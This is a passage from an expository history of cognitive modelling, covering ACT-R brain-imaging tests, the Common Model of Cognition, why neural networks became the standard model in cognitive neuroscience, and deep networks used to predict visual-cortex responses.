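A running ACT-R model produces a record of when each module was busy. To turn this record into a predicted BOLD signal, Anderson, Fincham and colleagues, in *A central circuit of the mind* (2008), assume that a module makes one small brain region work harder whenever it is busy. They describe the blood's response to a moment of activity, $t$ seconds later, by a standard curve $H$:

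$$H(t) = m\left(\frac{t}{s}\right)^{a} e^{-t/s}, \qquad B(t) = \int_0^t D(x)\,H(t-x)\,dx$$

The parameter $m$ sets the height of the curve, $s$ stretches it in time (this $s$ is not the noise in the memory equations), and $a$ sets its shape. $D(x)$ is the probability that the module is busy at time $x$. The integral adds up the delayed responses to all earlier moments of activity to give the predicted signal $B$.

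With the values used for one region, $a$ = 7 and $s$ = 0.63, the response peaks after 4.4 seconds. It reaches 18% of its peak after two seconds and is still at 22% after eight. Two retrievals one second apart therefore merge into a single bump, larger than the one a single retrieval would produce. If a module is busy for twice as long, the area under the predicted curve doubles, so a modeller can compare the total time a module was busy in different conditions even when its separate bursts of activity can't be told apart.

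The timings come from fitting the model to people's answers and response times, so the scans provide a separate check. They can test the model's predictions of the signal's shape and its relative size across conditions, but not its absolute size, because nothing in ACT-R determines $m$.

### Four regions

By 2008 Anderson's group had assigned ACT-R's four central modules to regions that often become active together in complex tasks:

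| Module | Region | What its activity depended on |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval (declarative) | Lateral inferior prefrontal cortex, on the side of the frontal lobe | How hard a fact was to retrieve, for example because it was old or resembled others |
| Problem representation (imaginal) | Posterior parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain | How much people had to change a mental picture, for example when planning moves in a puzzle |
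| Goal control | Anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes | How many mental steps the task required, with little effect of practice |
| Rule firing (procedural) | Head of the caudate nucleus, part of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain | How many rules the model fired, in fairly simple tasks |

Some researchers proposed other functions for these regions. One group argued that the prefrontal region selects among competing memories and does not retrieve them. ACT-R treats harder selection as longer retrieval, so it cannot represent this distinction. Others held that the cingulate detects errors or conflict between responses, as in the Stroop task. Anderson's group replied that in their experiments cingulate activity rose with difficulty on trials without errors, before people responded.

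The assignments also changed as data came in. In 2004 Anderson, Bothell and colleagues linked the goal buffer to a different part of the frontal lobe, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. Scans also helped persuade them to separate the goal and imaginal modules, which earlier versions had combined. Such revisions are reasonable, but only later experiments can test the new assignments.

### Two experiments on algebra and practice

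In 2003 Yulin Qin, Anderson and colleagues reported an experiment with an invented algebra, which kept the participants' school knowledge from affecting the results. The symbols ② and ③ stood for operations that undo each other. To solve ②P③4 ↔ ②5, a person had to get P alone on the left. They first moved ③4 to the right, where it became ②4, and then removed the ② in front of P by reversing the operations on the right, which gave P ↔ ③5③4. Problems required zero, one or two such changes, which people made in their heads before keying in the answer.

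People practised for five days and became much faster. In the base-level formula, each use of a fact about the symbols adds a term to the sum, so retrieving that fact takes less time and the prefrontal signal should shrink. Practice does not change how many times a person must alter the equation or press a key, so the parietal and motor signals should stay about the same. As predicted, the prefrontal response fell with practice, while the parietal and motor responses changed little. A general drop in effort would not explain why only the prefrontal response fell.

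A study of ordinary algebra, published the next year, complicated the result. Children aged 11 to 14 practised solving equations such as 7x + 1 = 29 for an hour a day for six days. By the last day, two-step equations took them about as long as one-step equations had on the first day of computer practice. As expected, the prefrontal region barely responded when the answer required no retrieval, and practice had almost no effect on the cingulate. But the parietal response also fell with practice, which had not happened in the adults. The model reproduced the children's results by learning new solution procedures as well as retrieving facts faster, which is plausible for beginners. The adult experiment could not have revealed this, so it gave little guidance about which regions would change in children.

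### Two minutes of mental arithmetic

Because the BOLD signal is slow, most early scanning studies used short, simple tasks and compared only the size of the response. In *The Image of Complexity* (2007), Anderson argued that long tasks suit the scanner better because events many seconds apart remain distinct in the signal, differences between conditions are larger, and the experimenter can teach everyone the same strategy. In *Using Brain Imaging to Extract the Structure of Complex Events* (2008), Anderson and Qin had people do a series of mental calculations that took about two minutes. They fitted an ACT-R model to the distribution of solution times and used it to predict the signal in six brain regions.

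The predictions held for the visual, prefrontal and cingulate regions. In the motor region, the only reliable deviations came from anticipatory hand movements. But the predictions were relatively poor for the parietal region and the caudate. The caudate had bursts of activity at the boundaries between parts of the task, and the number of rules the model fired did not predict them. This failure matters more than the others because caudate activity was supposed to reflect the firing of rules.

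### How the basal ganglia could fire a rule

The idea that the basal ganglia carry out rules came from their wiring. In ACT-R's account, a rule fires in four steps:

1. Cortical regions that hold the buffers send signals to the striatum, the entrance to the basal ganglia, which includes the caudate. The striatum recognizes a pattern that meets the rule's condition.
2. The striatum inhibits particular cells in the next structure, the pallidum.
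3. The pallidum normally inhibits the thalamus, a relay station in the middle of the brain. When some of its cells fall silent, they stop blocking one action.
4. The thalamus signals the cortex, which changes the contents of the buffers.

This sequence explains how the brain might choose among rules, but many rules also have to move information they have never handled before. A rule such as "if a sum has arrived, store it as x" has to work for any number. Andrea Stocco, Christian Lebiere and Anderson designed a neural network, the conditional routing model, to do this. In *The Role of the Basal Ganglia–Anterior Prefrontal Circuit*, Stocco, Lebiere and colleagues compare the model's striatum to a switchboard. Each cortical region has its own patch of cells in the striatum, with a compartment for every region that might receive the information.

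Suppose the retrieval region holds the number 7 as the pattern (1, 0, 1), and the number can go to either the store for x or the store for y. A control signal of (1, 0) opens the compartment for x:

| Compartment in the retrieval patch | Control signal | What the cells pass on |
|---|---|---|
| For x | 1 | (1, 0, 1) |
| For y | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |

A control signal of (0, 1) sends the same number to y, and it would send any other number there too. Multiplying one pattern by another in this way is a special case of Smolensky's tensor product, with the destination in place of the role. The network therefore does what a variable does in a production rule, although nobody has written a rule into it.

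Stocco and colleagues tested the idea by having ten people follow new instructions in the scanner. Letters stood for arithmetic operations, so "AExDy" meant "divide x by 3, add 1 to y, and multiply the results". Half of the problems used combinations of operations that people had already practised. An ACT-R model and the routing network both predicted that the basal ganglia would be more active while people carried out the instructions than while they read them, but only for new combinations. A cluster of cells in the right striatum showed this pattern. The evidence is preliminary because the sample was so small that the researchers had to use a lenient statistical threshold.

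### Doing two things at once

In 2008 Dario Salvucci and Niels Taatgen extended ACT-R to cover multitasking with a theory called threaded cognition. Each task runs as a separate thread, with its own goal and rules, and no central supervisor assigns turns. A thread takes a module as soon as it needs one and releases it when finished. If two threads need the procedural module at once, the one that has waited longer goes first. Tasks therefore interfere only when they need the same module at the same moment, so a person can easily talk while walking but has trouble talking while reading.

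The imaginal module is a particular bottleneck because it holds only one intermediate result. Borst, Taatgen and colleagues tested this in *The Neural Correlates of Problem States* (2010) with two tasks that alternated after every response. People subtracted ten-digit numbers column by column and typed ten-letter words. In the hard version of the subtraction task, they had to remember whether they had borrowed from the next column. In the hard version of the typing task, they had to remember how far they had got in the word. When both tasks were hard, the model had to move one result into declarative memory and retrieve the other at every step. In half of the trials, people also listened to a story.

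The researchers made their predictions before scanning anyone, which is a stricter test than fitting a model afterwards. The results from ten students were mixed. The visual and motor regions responded less strongly but for longer when the tasks were harder, as the model had predicted, because people spread the same number of glances and mouse clicks over more time. The parietal region showed the extra activity expected when both tasks were hard, but only when people were also listening to a story, and the effect was barely significant. The prefrontal region did not show the extra activity. Borst and colleagues suggested that people may retrieve a result they have just set aside too quickly for the scanner to detect it.

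A later test found a larger error. Until then, researchers had matched ACT-R's modules to brain regions partly by judgement. Borst, Nijboer and colleagues (2015), in *Using Data-Driven Model-Brain Mappings to Constrain Formal Models of Cognition*, instead searched the scans from five earlier experiments for the regions whose activity best matched each module. They then used the new map to test models of two other experiments:

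| Module | Variation explained in mental arithmetic | Variation explained in multitasking |
|---|---|---|
| Problem representation | 67% | 8% |
| Retrieval | 82% | 26% |
| Right hand | 89% | 88% |

In the second experiment, people tracked a moving dot, counted high tones, or compared each letter with the one shown two letters earlier, sometimes doing two of these at once. The model predicted most of the pattern in their errors and response times, but the scans showed that it was wrong about the mental steps in between. In the model, the imaginal module held the count of tones, but people may have repeated the number silently instead. The error did not count against ACT-R itself, because Borst and colleagues could blame the rules they had written for this task. Critics of Soar had described the same difficulty in testing an architecture in the 1990s.

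### Rules, or only modules?

A predicted BOLD signal depends only on when each module is busy. The production rules determine that schedule, but a neural network or a simple list of timed steps with the same schedule would predict the same signal. Anderson wrote in 2007 that his method could test any information-processing theory, and Borst and colleagues made the same point about theirs. A good fit in the prefrontal or parietal region therefore supports the model's division into modules and its timing of each one, but does not show that production rules connect them.

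The caudate could in principle provide more direct evidence, but it has not. In short tasks its activity closely resembles that of the other three regions, and in long ones the number of rules does not predict it. Stocco and Anderson had some success when they counted how much information the rules moved rather than how many rules there were, but a network that routes information would predict the same result. Other researchers have more often linked the caudate to learning from rewards. A better experiment of this kind might not settle the question either, because ACT-R's rules fire about 50 milliseconds apart and blood flow takes more than four seconds to respond.

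Stocco and colleagues' experiment shows the problem especially clearly, because the rule-based model and the network made the same prediction about the basal ganglia. The researchers noted that people can follow an instruction they have never heard before, an ability that is fairly easy to program in a production system but hard to achieve in a network. This supports rules as a description of what people can do, regardless of the scan results.

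### The Common Model of Cognition

In 2017 John Laird, Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom, who had worked on Soar, ACT-R and a newer architecture called Sigma, described the design these systems had come to share. They called it a standard model of the mind, and it later became known as the Common Model of Cognition. It has five parts: perception, action, working memory, declarative memory and procedural memory. Procedural memory selects one action about every 50 milliseconds, and complex thinking consists of long sequences of these cycles.

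Stocco, the three proposers and others tested this layout in 2021 on scans of 200 people doing seven tasks, including gambling, listening to stories and remembering pictures. The scans came from the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection of brain data. For each task, the researchers identified a brain region for each of the five parts and estimated how strongly activity in one region influenced activity in the others. They then compared the Common Model with six other layouts from neuroscience, three in which regions form a hierarchy and three in which a central hub connects to the rest. The Common Model fitted best in every task, by a wide margin.

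This evidence is broader than any single ACT-R experiment, because it covers many people and tasks that the modellers had not designed. But the researchers tested which brain regions influence one another, and their equations contain no symbols or rules. A connectionist could therefore accept the layout that did best and build every part of it from neural networks.

Das Chakladar (2024), in *Cortex level connectivity between ACT-R modules during EEG-based n-back task*, estimated the flow of information between the brain regions linked to ACT-R's modules while people did a memory task. The study used EEG, which records electrical activity at the scalp and can track changes within milliseconds. EEG could help determine the order in which modules act, which the BOLD signal blurs, although it locates activity less precisely.

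Laird and colleagues have kept extending the Common Model. In 2025 he, Lebiere, Rosenbloom and Stocco proposed adding metacognition, the ability to reason about one's own thinking. Working memory would hold explicit descriptions of what the system knows and is doing, and the system would reason about them using its existing rules. The same year, Robert Wray, James Kirk and Laird compared designs that recur in cognitive architectures with those of software agents built on large language models, neural networks trained on huge amounts of text, and found that some of the designs had reappeared in the agents.

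## Why neural networks became the usual model in cognitive neuroscience

Few brain researchers outside the groups working with ACT-R used production systems. Besold and colleagues wrote in 2017 that interest in mapping the mind onto the brain had long kept neural networks ahead, and that in cognitive neuroscience "symbolic modelling is now rare". The most prominent exceptions they named were studies by Anderson's and Taatgen's groups. They gave no figures, their survey collects their own views, and one of them, Howard Bowman, builds neural network models of attention, so their account needs checking.

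### What the counts show

The largest counts of papers don't settle whether neural networks became the usual model in cognitive neuroscience. Senden (2026), in *The evolving landscape of neuroscience*, grouped 461,316 papers from 1999 to 2023 into 175 clusters by the similarity of their abstracts, then had a language model describe each cluster. Computational modelling featured in 46% of the clusters, but that label covers any mathematical or simulated model, so it doesn't separate neural networks from rule-based models. No cluster had formed around a theory, and only 3% contained work that developed or criticized theories. Neuroscientists evidently group themselves by disease, method or mental ability, so a camp of modellers would be hard to see in these clusters even if it existed.

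*A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience* (Fontaine, 2025) found terms from artificial intelligence in the titles or abstracts of 26,374 out of 855,691 neuroscience papers from 1970 to 2020, about 3%. Interest was greatest in research on neurodegenerative disease, where such tools often serve to analyse clinical data, such as scans for signs of early dementia, rather than to model how people think.

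*Can We Talk?* (Bruer, 2009) examined the origins of cognitive neuroscience through 28 researchers who were prominent in the study of attention in the mid-1980s. It measured how often later papers cited them together. By 1990 a separate group of cognitive neuroscientists had appeared, and most of its leading members were scanning brains.

Early brain-imaging studies did not require a working computational model of the mind. According to Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Cognitive computational neuroscience*, early brain imagers took the box-and-arrow diagrams of cognitive psychology and looked for their components in the brain. A typical study might compare scans of people reading words with scans of the same people looking at meaningless shapes, and call the region that differed the site of word recognition. Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe this as a step forward in engaging with the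 brain but a step back in computational rigour. In their view, cognitive science and cognitive neuroscience parted ways in the 1990s, and the imagers began testing narrow hypotheses one at a time.

Brain imaging produced solid findings. Researchers found regions of the human brain that respond especially to faces, then similar regions in monkeys that earlier electrode recordings had missed. Physiologists then put electrodes in the monkey regions and found dense populations of face-selective cells. Yet in 2018 there was still no definitive model of how those cells recognize a face.

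Kriegeskorte and Douglas say that nobody had yet worked out how to test task-performing models against brain activity. This is fair for brain scanning, but in neuropsychology Hinton and Shallice had already compared a damaged network with patients in 1991. Networks therefore became the usual models among the minority of cognitive neuroscientists who built models.

### What a unit could stand for

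The most obvious explanation is that the parts of a network have counterparts in the brain. By the late 1990s modellers had compared lost connections to a stroke, lower gain to a shortage of dopamine, and patterns with few active units to memories in the hippocampus. Even a paper critical of connectionism, *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026), concedes that connectionist models, unlike symbolic ones, "looked mappable to neurobiological structures".

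ACT-R also maps onto the brain, but it assigns whole modules to whole regions. To predict what happens when disease kills a third of the cells in the caudate, a modeller would have to decide how to damage the matching rule-firing mechanism, for example by slowing its cycles, making its choices noisier or removing rules. The architecture gives no reason to prefer one of these. A network modeller can remove a third of the units and run the program, although, as Small pointed out, the choice of which units to remove is still open.

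The mapping also gave modellers a common vocabulary with physiologists, who record how strongly individual cells fire. A physiologist can look for a cell that stays active while a monkey remembers an instruction, but it is much less clear how to look for a production rule.

### "Unrealistic in almost every respect"

Critics replied that the models were neural in name only. Francis Crick, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and later studied the brain, knew the San Diego group's work well and had written a chapter for its books. In his *Nature* article *The recent excitement about neural networks* (1989), he wrote that most of the networks were "unrealistic in important respects". Russell Anderson, in *Biased Random-Walk Learning*, quotes a harsher line from the same article, that networks trained by backpropagation are "unrealistic in almost every respect".

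Crick's best-known objection to backpropagation is that it would require signals to travel backwards through neurons. Suppose a hidden unit connects to an output unit through a weight of −2, and the output unit's error signal is −0.125. Backpropagation starts calculating the hidden unit's share of the error by multiplying these two numbers. In a brain, the output cell would hold the error signal, and the weight would be the strength of a synapse at the far end of the hidden cell's axon, the fibre that carries its signals away. As *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) explains Crick's point, the information would have to go backwards along the axon, which doesn't fit realistic models of how neurons work.

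*Advancing the Biological Plausibility and Efficacy of Hebbian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) adds an objection based on Dale's principle, which holds that a neuron releases the same chemical transmitters at all its synapses and therefore either excites or inhibits other cells. Units in most networks do both. In the Stroop model, for example, the hidden unit for the word RED excites one response and inhibits the other.

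Modellers can repair some of these faults. A unit that excites and inhibits could stand for a small group of cells that includes an inhibitory one. Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed in 2014 that a network can learn when errors return through separate connections with fixed random weights, because the forward weights gradually adapt to them. Randall O'Reilly had developed another method in the 1990s. The network first settles on a guess, then settles again with the correct outcome present. In its symmetrical form, the rule for the weight between two units with activations $x$ and $y$ is:

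$$\Delta w = \eta\,(x^{+}y^{+} - x^{-}y^{-})$$

The plus signs mark activations with the outcome present, and the minus signs mark activations during the guess. If the sending unit is at 0.8 both times and the receiving unit rises from 0.4 to 0.9, a learning rate of 0.1 raises the weight by 0.1 × (0.72 − 0.32) = 0.04. To make this change, a synapse would need only the activity of the two cells it connects. The error reaches hidden units as a change in their activity, through ordinary two-way connections. The method assumes that these connections are about equally strong in both directions and that the brain can keep the guess separate from the outcome.

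Russell Anderson and Hans Bremermann had proposed a cruder method in 1989. They changed all the weights at random, kept the change if performance improved, and repeated the process. A single signal broadcast to every synapse would be enough to guide this learning. Their networks learned exclusive-or and parity this way, usually more slowly than with backpropagation. In a problem with only three adjustable numbers, the random path to the best solution was on average 39% longer than the direct one. That figure is a poor guide to large networks, because a random change to thousands of weights at once is almost always a poor approximation to the best change.

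Most modellers of reading, memory and attention kept using backpropagation anyway. *Connectionism Reconsidered* concludes from this that biological plausibility can't be the reason for choosing a network trained this way. Crick was less dismissive than his most quoted sentence suggests. In a recorded interview, he called parallel distributed processing "more brain-like" than the way people program an ordinary computer, and thought ideas based on it would probably become more useful, though nobody could be sure.

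### Seidenberg's defence

If a network's details are wrong, a modeller has to explain what it teaches us about the mind. In 1991 the psychologist Michael McCloskey argued that a network that simulates a behaviour is not yet a theory of it, because its maker may not know why it works. Mark Seidenberg, also a psychologist, replied in *Connectionist Models and Cognitive Theory* (1993) by distinguishing two uses of networks. A researcher can use a network to implement an existing theory, much as one might use a statistical tool to analyse complex data. Or the researcher can derive theories from a few general principles, such as distributed representation and gradual learning, that apply to many abilities. Seidenberg thought that only theories of the second kind could explain behaviour as well as describe it.

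Seidenberg's example was the model of reading aloud that he and McClelland had published in 1989. Goldsmith (1998), in *Connectionist Modeling and Theorizing*, lists its claims. According to the model, the mind has no separate entry for each word, and one process pronounces regular words, exceptions such as *have*, and invented words. The model also linked two facts that psychologists had treated separately, that people read common words faster and that they read words with typical pronunciations faster. These claims are about reading, so experiments can provide evidence against them regardless of how neurons work.

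In 1998 the psychologist Christopher Green renewed the criticism of network models. A network has hundreds of units and thousands of weights, he wrote, and none of them corresponds to anything in the behaviour the way a variable or a rule does in a symbolic program. He argued that networks could be serious theories only as literal models of the brain, using only properties that neurons are known to have. Goldsmith replied that the theory is what a modeller learns from the network. Plaut and Shallice, for instance, had varied the features of their dyslexia model one by one and concluded that attractors mattered but the exact layout of the layers did not.

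Goldsmith's reply preserves the case for connectionism as psychology, but it gives up the argument that networks have a special connection to the brain. He argues that connectionists are no more obliged to use facts about the brain than symbolic theorists are, and that their kind of computation would be worth studying even if an engineer had invented it. In practice modellers used both defences, depending on who was asking. The early models probably won over neuroscientists because a few of their quantities, mainly activity, connection strength and overlap between patterns, had rough physical counterparts. Many neuroscientists were content to treat the learning rule as a convenient way of finding weights. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* reverses the biological argument and suggests doubting a proposed brain mechanism if it makes no sense as an account of thinking.

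### Learning and synapses

Networks can also learn from experience, which *Connectionism and the mind*, a textbook by Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2002), lists among their attractions. By 1990 physiologists had shown that some synapses grow stronger when the cells on both sides are active together, roughly as Hebb had proposed. A channel in the receiving cell, the NMDA receptor, opens only if the sending cell has released a transmitter and the receiving cell is already active, because activity drives out a magnesium ion that otherwise blocks the channel. Calcium then enters and appears to start the strengthening. Neuroscientists knew of no comparable mechanism for building a production rule.

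But Hebb's rule alone can't reliably train a network with hidden units on problems such as parity, so this discovery supported the general idea of changeable weights, but not the method by which most psychologists' networks learned. The receptor also isn't involved in all learning. A drug that blocks it stopped animals from learning a maze but not from learning maternal behaviour.

Kriegeskorte and Douglas write that a network that learns to recognize objects from labelled pictures may be a good model of adult vision, but not of how vision develops, because no child receives nearly that many labels. Symbolic models could learn too. Soar learned by forming chunks, and ACT-R predicted which brain regions would respond less after practice. Networks had an advantage in explaining how experience shapes perception or vocabulary over years, where no one knows which rules a learner starts with.

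### Software without hardware

Some symbolic theorists left the study of the brain to others. Besold and colleagues reconstruct their reasoning as an analogy with computers. A compiler translates every program into machine instructions by the same fixed procedure, so everything that makes one program differ from another is in the software, which is symbolic. If the mind is like this, the translation into neurons is a fixed and uninteresting step that psychologists can ignore.

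Fodor and Pylyshyn thought psychology could largely ignore the brain, but the builders of production systems took it into account. Newell derived Soar's timing from the speed of neurons, and Anderson's group used brain imaging. The imaging work began only around 2000, however, when cognitive neuroscience already had its own centres and network modellers had been working with neurologists for a decade.

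Cognitive neuroscientists, in turn, paid little attention to the symbolic side's arguments. In 2002 the linguist Ray Jackendoff described four problems that any theory of language in the brain must solve, and complained that cognitive neuroscientists had not widely recognized them. One is how to represent two things of the same kind, as in "the little star is beside the big star". If one unit stands for *star*, it can't be on twice, and if the units for *little* and *big* are also on, nothing records which star is which. *Vector Symbolic Architectures answer Jackendoff's challenges for cognitive neuroscience* proposes a solution, a family of networks that combine patterns by multiplying them, much as Smolensky did, but keep the result the same size. The paper describes these networks as "little-known". Networks evidently became the usual model even though most modellers had not answered the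 symbolic side's main criticism.

Symbolic modellers also did other work, some of it very successful. In 1983 Stuart Card, Thomas Moran and Newell published a method for predicting how long a skilled person takes to do a task on a computer, by listing the goals, the steps and the rules for choosing among methods. Wayne Gray, Bonnie John and Michael Atwood later used it to predict that telephone operators would be slower on a proposed new workstation than on their old one, and a trial with operators confirmed the prediction. Kenneth Koedinger, Anderson and colleagues reported in 1997 that Pittsburgh students who used a tutoring program based on production rules did about 15% better on standardized algebra tests than students in comparison classes.

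Such projects may have drawn people away from the brain, but the evidence for this is thin. Anderson's group worked on both tutoring and the brain, and its tutoring work began in the 1980s, long before it used brain scanners. Symbolic modelling also remained popular in cognitive science. *Sequential Coordination of Deep Models for Learning Visual Arithmetic* (2018) reports that production systems "still enjoy a strong following" there, though they had gone out of favour in mainstream AI.

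### Grants, centres and textbooks

Two private foundations helped cognitive neuroscience become an organized field. In 1989 the James S. McDonnell Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts put up $12 million to bring neurobiologists and cognitive scientists together. According to Pennisi's *Two Foundations Collaborate On Cognitive Neuroscience*, more than a dozen universities competed for six planned centre grants of $1.2 million each. That December, the Los Angeles Times' *La Jolla Institutions to Create Brain Research Center* reported that eight grants went to Arizona, Dartmouth, Johns Hopkins, MIT, the Montreal Neurological Institute, Oregon, Oxford and a group of three institutions in La Jolla, California.

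The La Jolla centre shows how this could help network modelling. Its director, Terrence Sejnowski, had invented the Boltzmann machine with Hinton, and its grant paid for eight graduate students and four postdoctoral fellows. The programme also offered individual researchers $30,000 a year for two years. According to Dupont's *New Funding for Cognitive Neuroscience*, the programme preferred projects that combined at least two subfields. Network modellers who already shared a vocabulary with physiologists were well placed to propose such projects.

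They were not the only ones, though. Michael Gazzaniga, known for studying patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically separated, led the Dartmouth centre. When he moved to the University of California, Davis, the James S. McDonnell Foundation gave him $480,000 in 1993. Brown, where James Anderson had kept working on networks while they were out of favour, applied for a centre but did not get one. The programme funded research connecting mind and brain in general, and it can't have started the revival of networks, because it began three years after the PDP volumes.

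A later centre, the Center for the Neural Basis of Cognition, was more closely tied to modelling. Carnegie Mellon and the University of Pittsburgh founded it in 1994, with McClelland as one of its first directors. Newell, Simon and John Anderson had made Carnegie Mellon the leading university for production systems, but its students could now learn to model the brain with networks instead. O'Reilly trained there. In 2000 he and Yuko Munakata published *Computational Explorations in Cognitive Neuroscience*, a textbook with free software whose networks used the two-phase learning rule and kept excitation separate from inhibition. A student could work through models of vision, memory, language and the frontal lobes in one semester. ACT-R also had free software and a tutorial, but the tutorial was about psychology, and most of its exercises did not involve the brain.

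Some of the enthusiasm for neural networks was fashion. The Scientist's *Of Great God Cybernetics And His Fair-Haired Child* reported Seymour Papert's concession that they had replaced AI as the favourite child of computational science. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert retold the history as a fairy tale about two sisters, one natural and one artificial, and suspected that the story contributed to connectionism's "aura of excitement". He admitted that he was not neutral, since the usual version cast him as a villain.

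Fashion explains the popularity of neural networks in the late 1980s better than it explains what followed. In Rothe and colleagues' conference record, networks became less common, and the remaining work shifted towards neurons and brain circuits. If excitement had been the main cause, networks should have faded among brain researchers too. They lasted best where researchers could compare them with cells, which favours the explanation based on their units and connections. Grants and textbooks then made networks the usual choice, because most students use the tools their supervisors know. This ordering of causes rests on dates and one conference, and a count of models in cognitive neuroscience journals could still overturn it.

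### Where symbolic models held on

Symbolic models lasted longest in the study of planning and control. Kriegeskorte and Douglas, and independently Besold and colleagues, say that neural networks do well at modelling processes close to the senses and muscles, as well as memory and attention, but less well at modelling other processes further from the senses and muscles. Besold and colleagues add that few neural models try to cover the whole mind, while several symbolic models do.

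Tim Shallice used both kinds of model. He built the dyslexia network with Hinton, and he modelled planning with Richard Cooper in COGENT, a system in which a modeller draws boxes that contain production rules and run in parallel. In the 1980s he and Donald Norman had proposed that familiar actions run automatically, and that a supervisory system, which depends on the frontal lobes, takes over when habit isn't enough. Psychologists call this kind of control central executive function.

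Their test cases include the Tower of Hanoi, in which a person moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move the bottom disc of three, the person must first move the two above it to the spare peg, which requires first moving the top one out of the way. One rule covers every disc. If something blocks a move, moving it becomes the next goal, and the program keeps the unfinished goals in memory. Three discs take seven moves, and each extra disc roughly doubles the number. A network has to hold the same unfinished goals as patterns of activity without mixing them up.

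The neuroscientist John Duncan studied how people follow instructions they have just received. For example, a rule might say that if all the letters on one side of the screen are capitals, and an arrow on the other side points up and to the right, the person should respond in the direction of the big triangle. Performance on such tasks correlates strongly with fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems, and the tasks activate brain regions involved in effortful control. In 2008 Duncan and colleagues reported that people sometimes ignore a rule they can still recite. This happened more when the full set of instructions was more complicated, but making one part of the task harder while people were doing it did not cause it.

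Many errors seem to happen when people mix up parts of different rules. For example, someone told to press left for capitals and right for an upward arrow may press right for capitals, joining the condition of one rule to the action of the other. Besold and colleagues think a production system could represent this naturally, as a rule with the wrong action. They are suggesting a model, and cite no program that reproduces how often people make each mistake.

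Network modellers have also tried to explain how the brain follows rules and carries out routines. Mattia Rigotti and colleagues proposed in 2010 that frontal cells with random connections respond to arbitrary combinations of task and stimulus, much as Rosenblatt's association units responded to arbitrary combinations of points. With enough such cells, a network can learn a new rule by changing only the weights on their outputs. In 2004 Matthew Botvinick and David Plaut trained a network to make coffee and tea step by step, with no explicit plan, and found that adding noise made it skip and repeat steps as patients do. Cooper and Shallice objected that the network lacked the goals that let people vary a routine.

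Besold and colleagues suggest that a researcher first write a symbolic model of the behaviour and then translate it into a network by a systematic procedure, as a compiler would. Such procedures exist for several kinds of logic, but they produce networks of simple, idealized units. A physiologist would need the translation to produce cells with realistic membranes, separate excitation and inhibition, and a plausible way of learning.

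## Deep neural networks as models of the brain, 2012 to 2026

The networks that spread through cognitive neuroscience in the 1990s performed small, simplified versions of human tasks. Hinton and Shallice's dyslexia network was trained on 40 words, and no model of the visual system could name the objects in ordinary photographs. In 2012 a network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The right category was missing from the network's five best guesses in 15.3% of cases, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Neuroscientists now had a model that could do one of the brain's tasks with the same kind of input, and they could ask whether it worked the same way.

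In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, reprinted in 2017, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton describe a network with 650,000 units and 60 million weights, which backpropagation adjusted using 1.2 million labelled photographs. Five of its eight layers are convolutional, meaning that each unit takes input from a small patch of the layer below and many units share the same weights, so the network can detect the same feature anywhere in the picture. Fukushima's neocognitron already worked this way in 1980. The main changes since then were a larger supply of labelled photographs and faster computers. Millière (2024), in *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning*, also credits better training techniques, and argues that deep networks have overcome in practice many of the limits that critics once saw in connectionism.

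### Predicting a cell from a network

In monkeys and people, recognizing an object depends on a chain of brain regions called the ventral stream, which starts at the back of the brain. Cells in V1, near the start, respond to edges. Cells in inferior temporal cortex (IT), at the end, respond to whole objects such as faces, even when the objects move or change size. V4 lies between V1 and IT. Before 2012, neuroscientists could predict the responses of V1 cells fairly well but had no good model of V4 or IT.

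A network can supply one by way of an encoding model, which predicts measured brain activity from the features that a computational model computes for the same stimulus. The usual procedure is:

1. Show many pictures to an animal or a person and measure the response at each recording site, such as an electrode or a small block of tissue in a brain scan.
2. Run the same pictures through the network and note the activation of the units in one layer.
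3. Using some of the pictures, find the weighted sum of these activations that comes closest to the site's responses (linear regression). The network itself does not change.
4. Use the same weights to predict the site's responses to the remaining pictures, and compare the predictions with the measurements.
5. Divide the result by the noise ceiling, the best score that the reliability of the data allows.

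Suppose that a layer has two units. For three pictures their activations are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and a recording site fires 12, 4 and 13 times a second. The best weights are 11 and 3, which give 11, 3 and 14. The researcher then tries these weights on new pictures:

| New picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Predicted rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Boat | 0.5 | 1.5 | 10 | 6 |
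| Dog | 1.5 | 0.5 | 18 | 22 |
| Face | 2 | 0 | 22 | 18 |

The predictions correlate with the measurements at 0.8, so they account for 0.8², or 64%, of the variance. Even a perfect model could not reach 100%, because a cell never responds to the same picture in exactly the same way twice. To find out how much is repeatable, researchers show each picture many times, average the odd and the even presentations separately, and correlate the two sets of averages. If $r$ is the model's correlation with the data and $h$ is the correlation between the two halves, the model's share of the explainable variance is:

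$$\frac{r^2}{2h/(1+h)}$$

The denominator corrects for the fact that all the presentations together are more reliable than half of them. If $h$ is 0.67, the denominator is 0.8, and the model explains 0.64/0.8, or 80%, of what any model could explain. Step 4 matters because a layer with thousands of units can fit almost any small set of responses perfectly, even meaningless ones.

In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) recorded from 168 sites in the inferior temporal cortex (IT) and 128 in visual area V4 of two macaques. The monkeys looked at 5,760 pictures of animals, boats, faces and other objects, in varied positions and on unrelated backgrounds. The researchers also generated nearly 6,000 small networks and scored each one on how well it sorted the pictures into categories and how well it predicted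 IT responses. The two scores correlated at 0.55 among networks chosen at random and at 0.78 among networks that a search had selected for good sorting. The best of the networks selected for sorting predicted IT responses as well as networks selected for predicting them.

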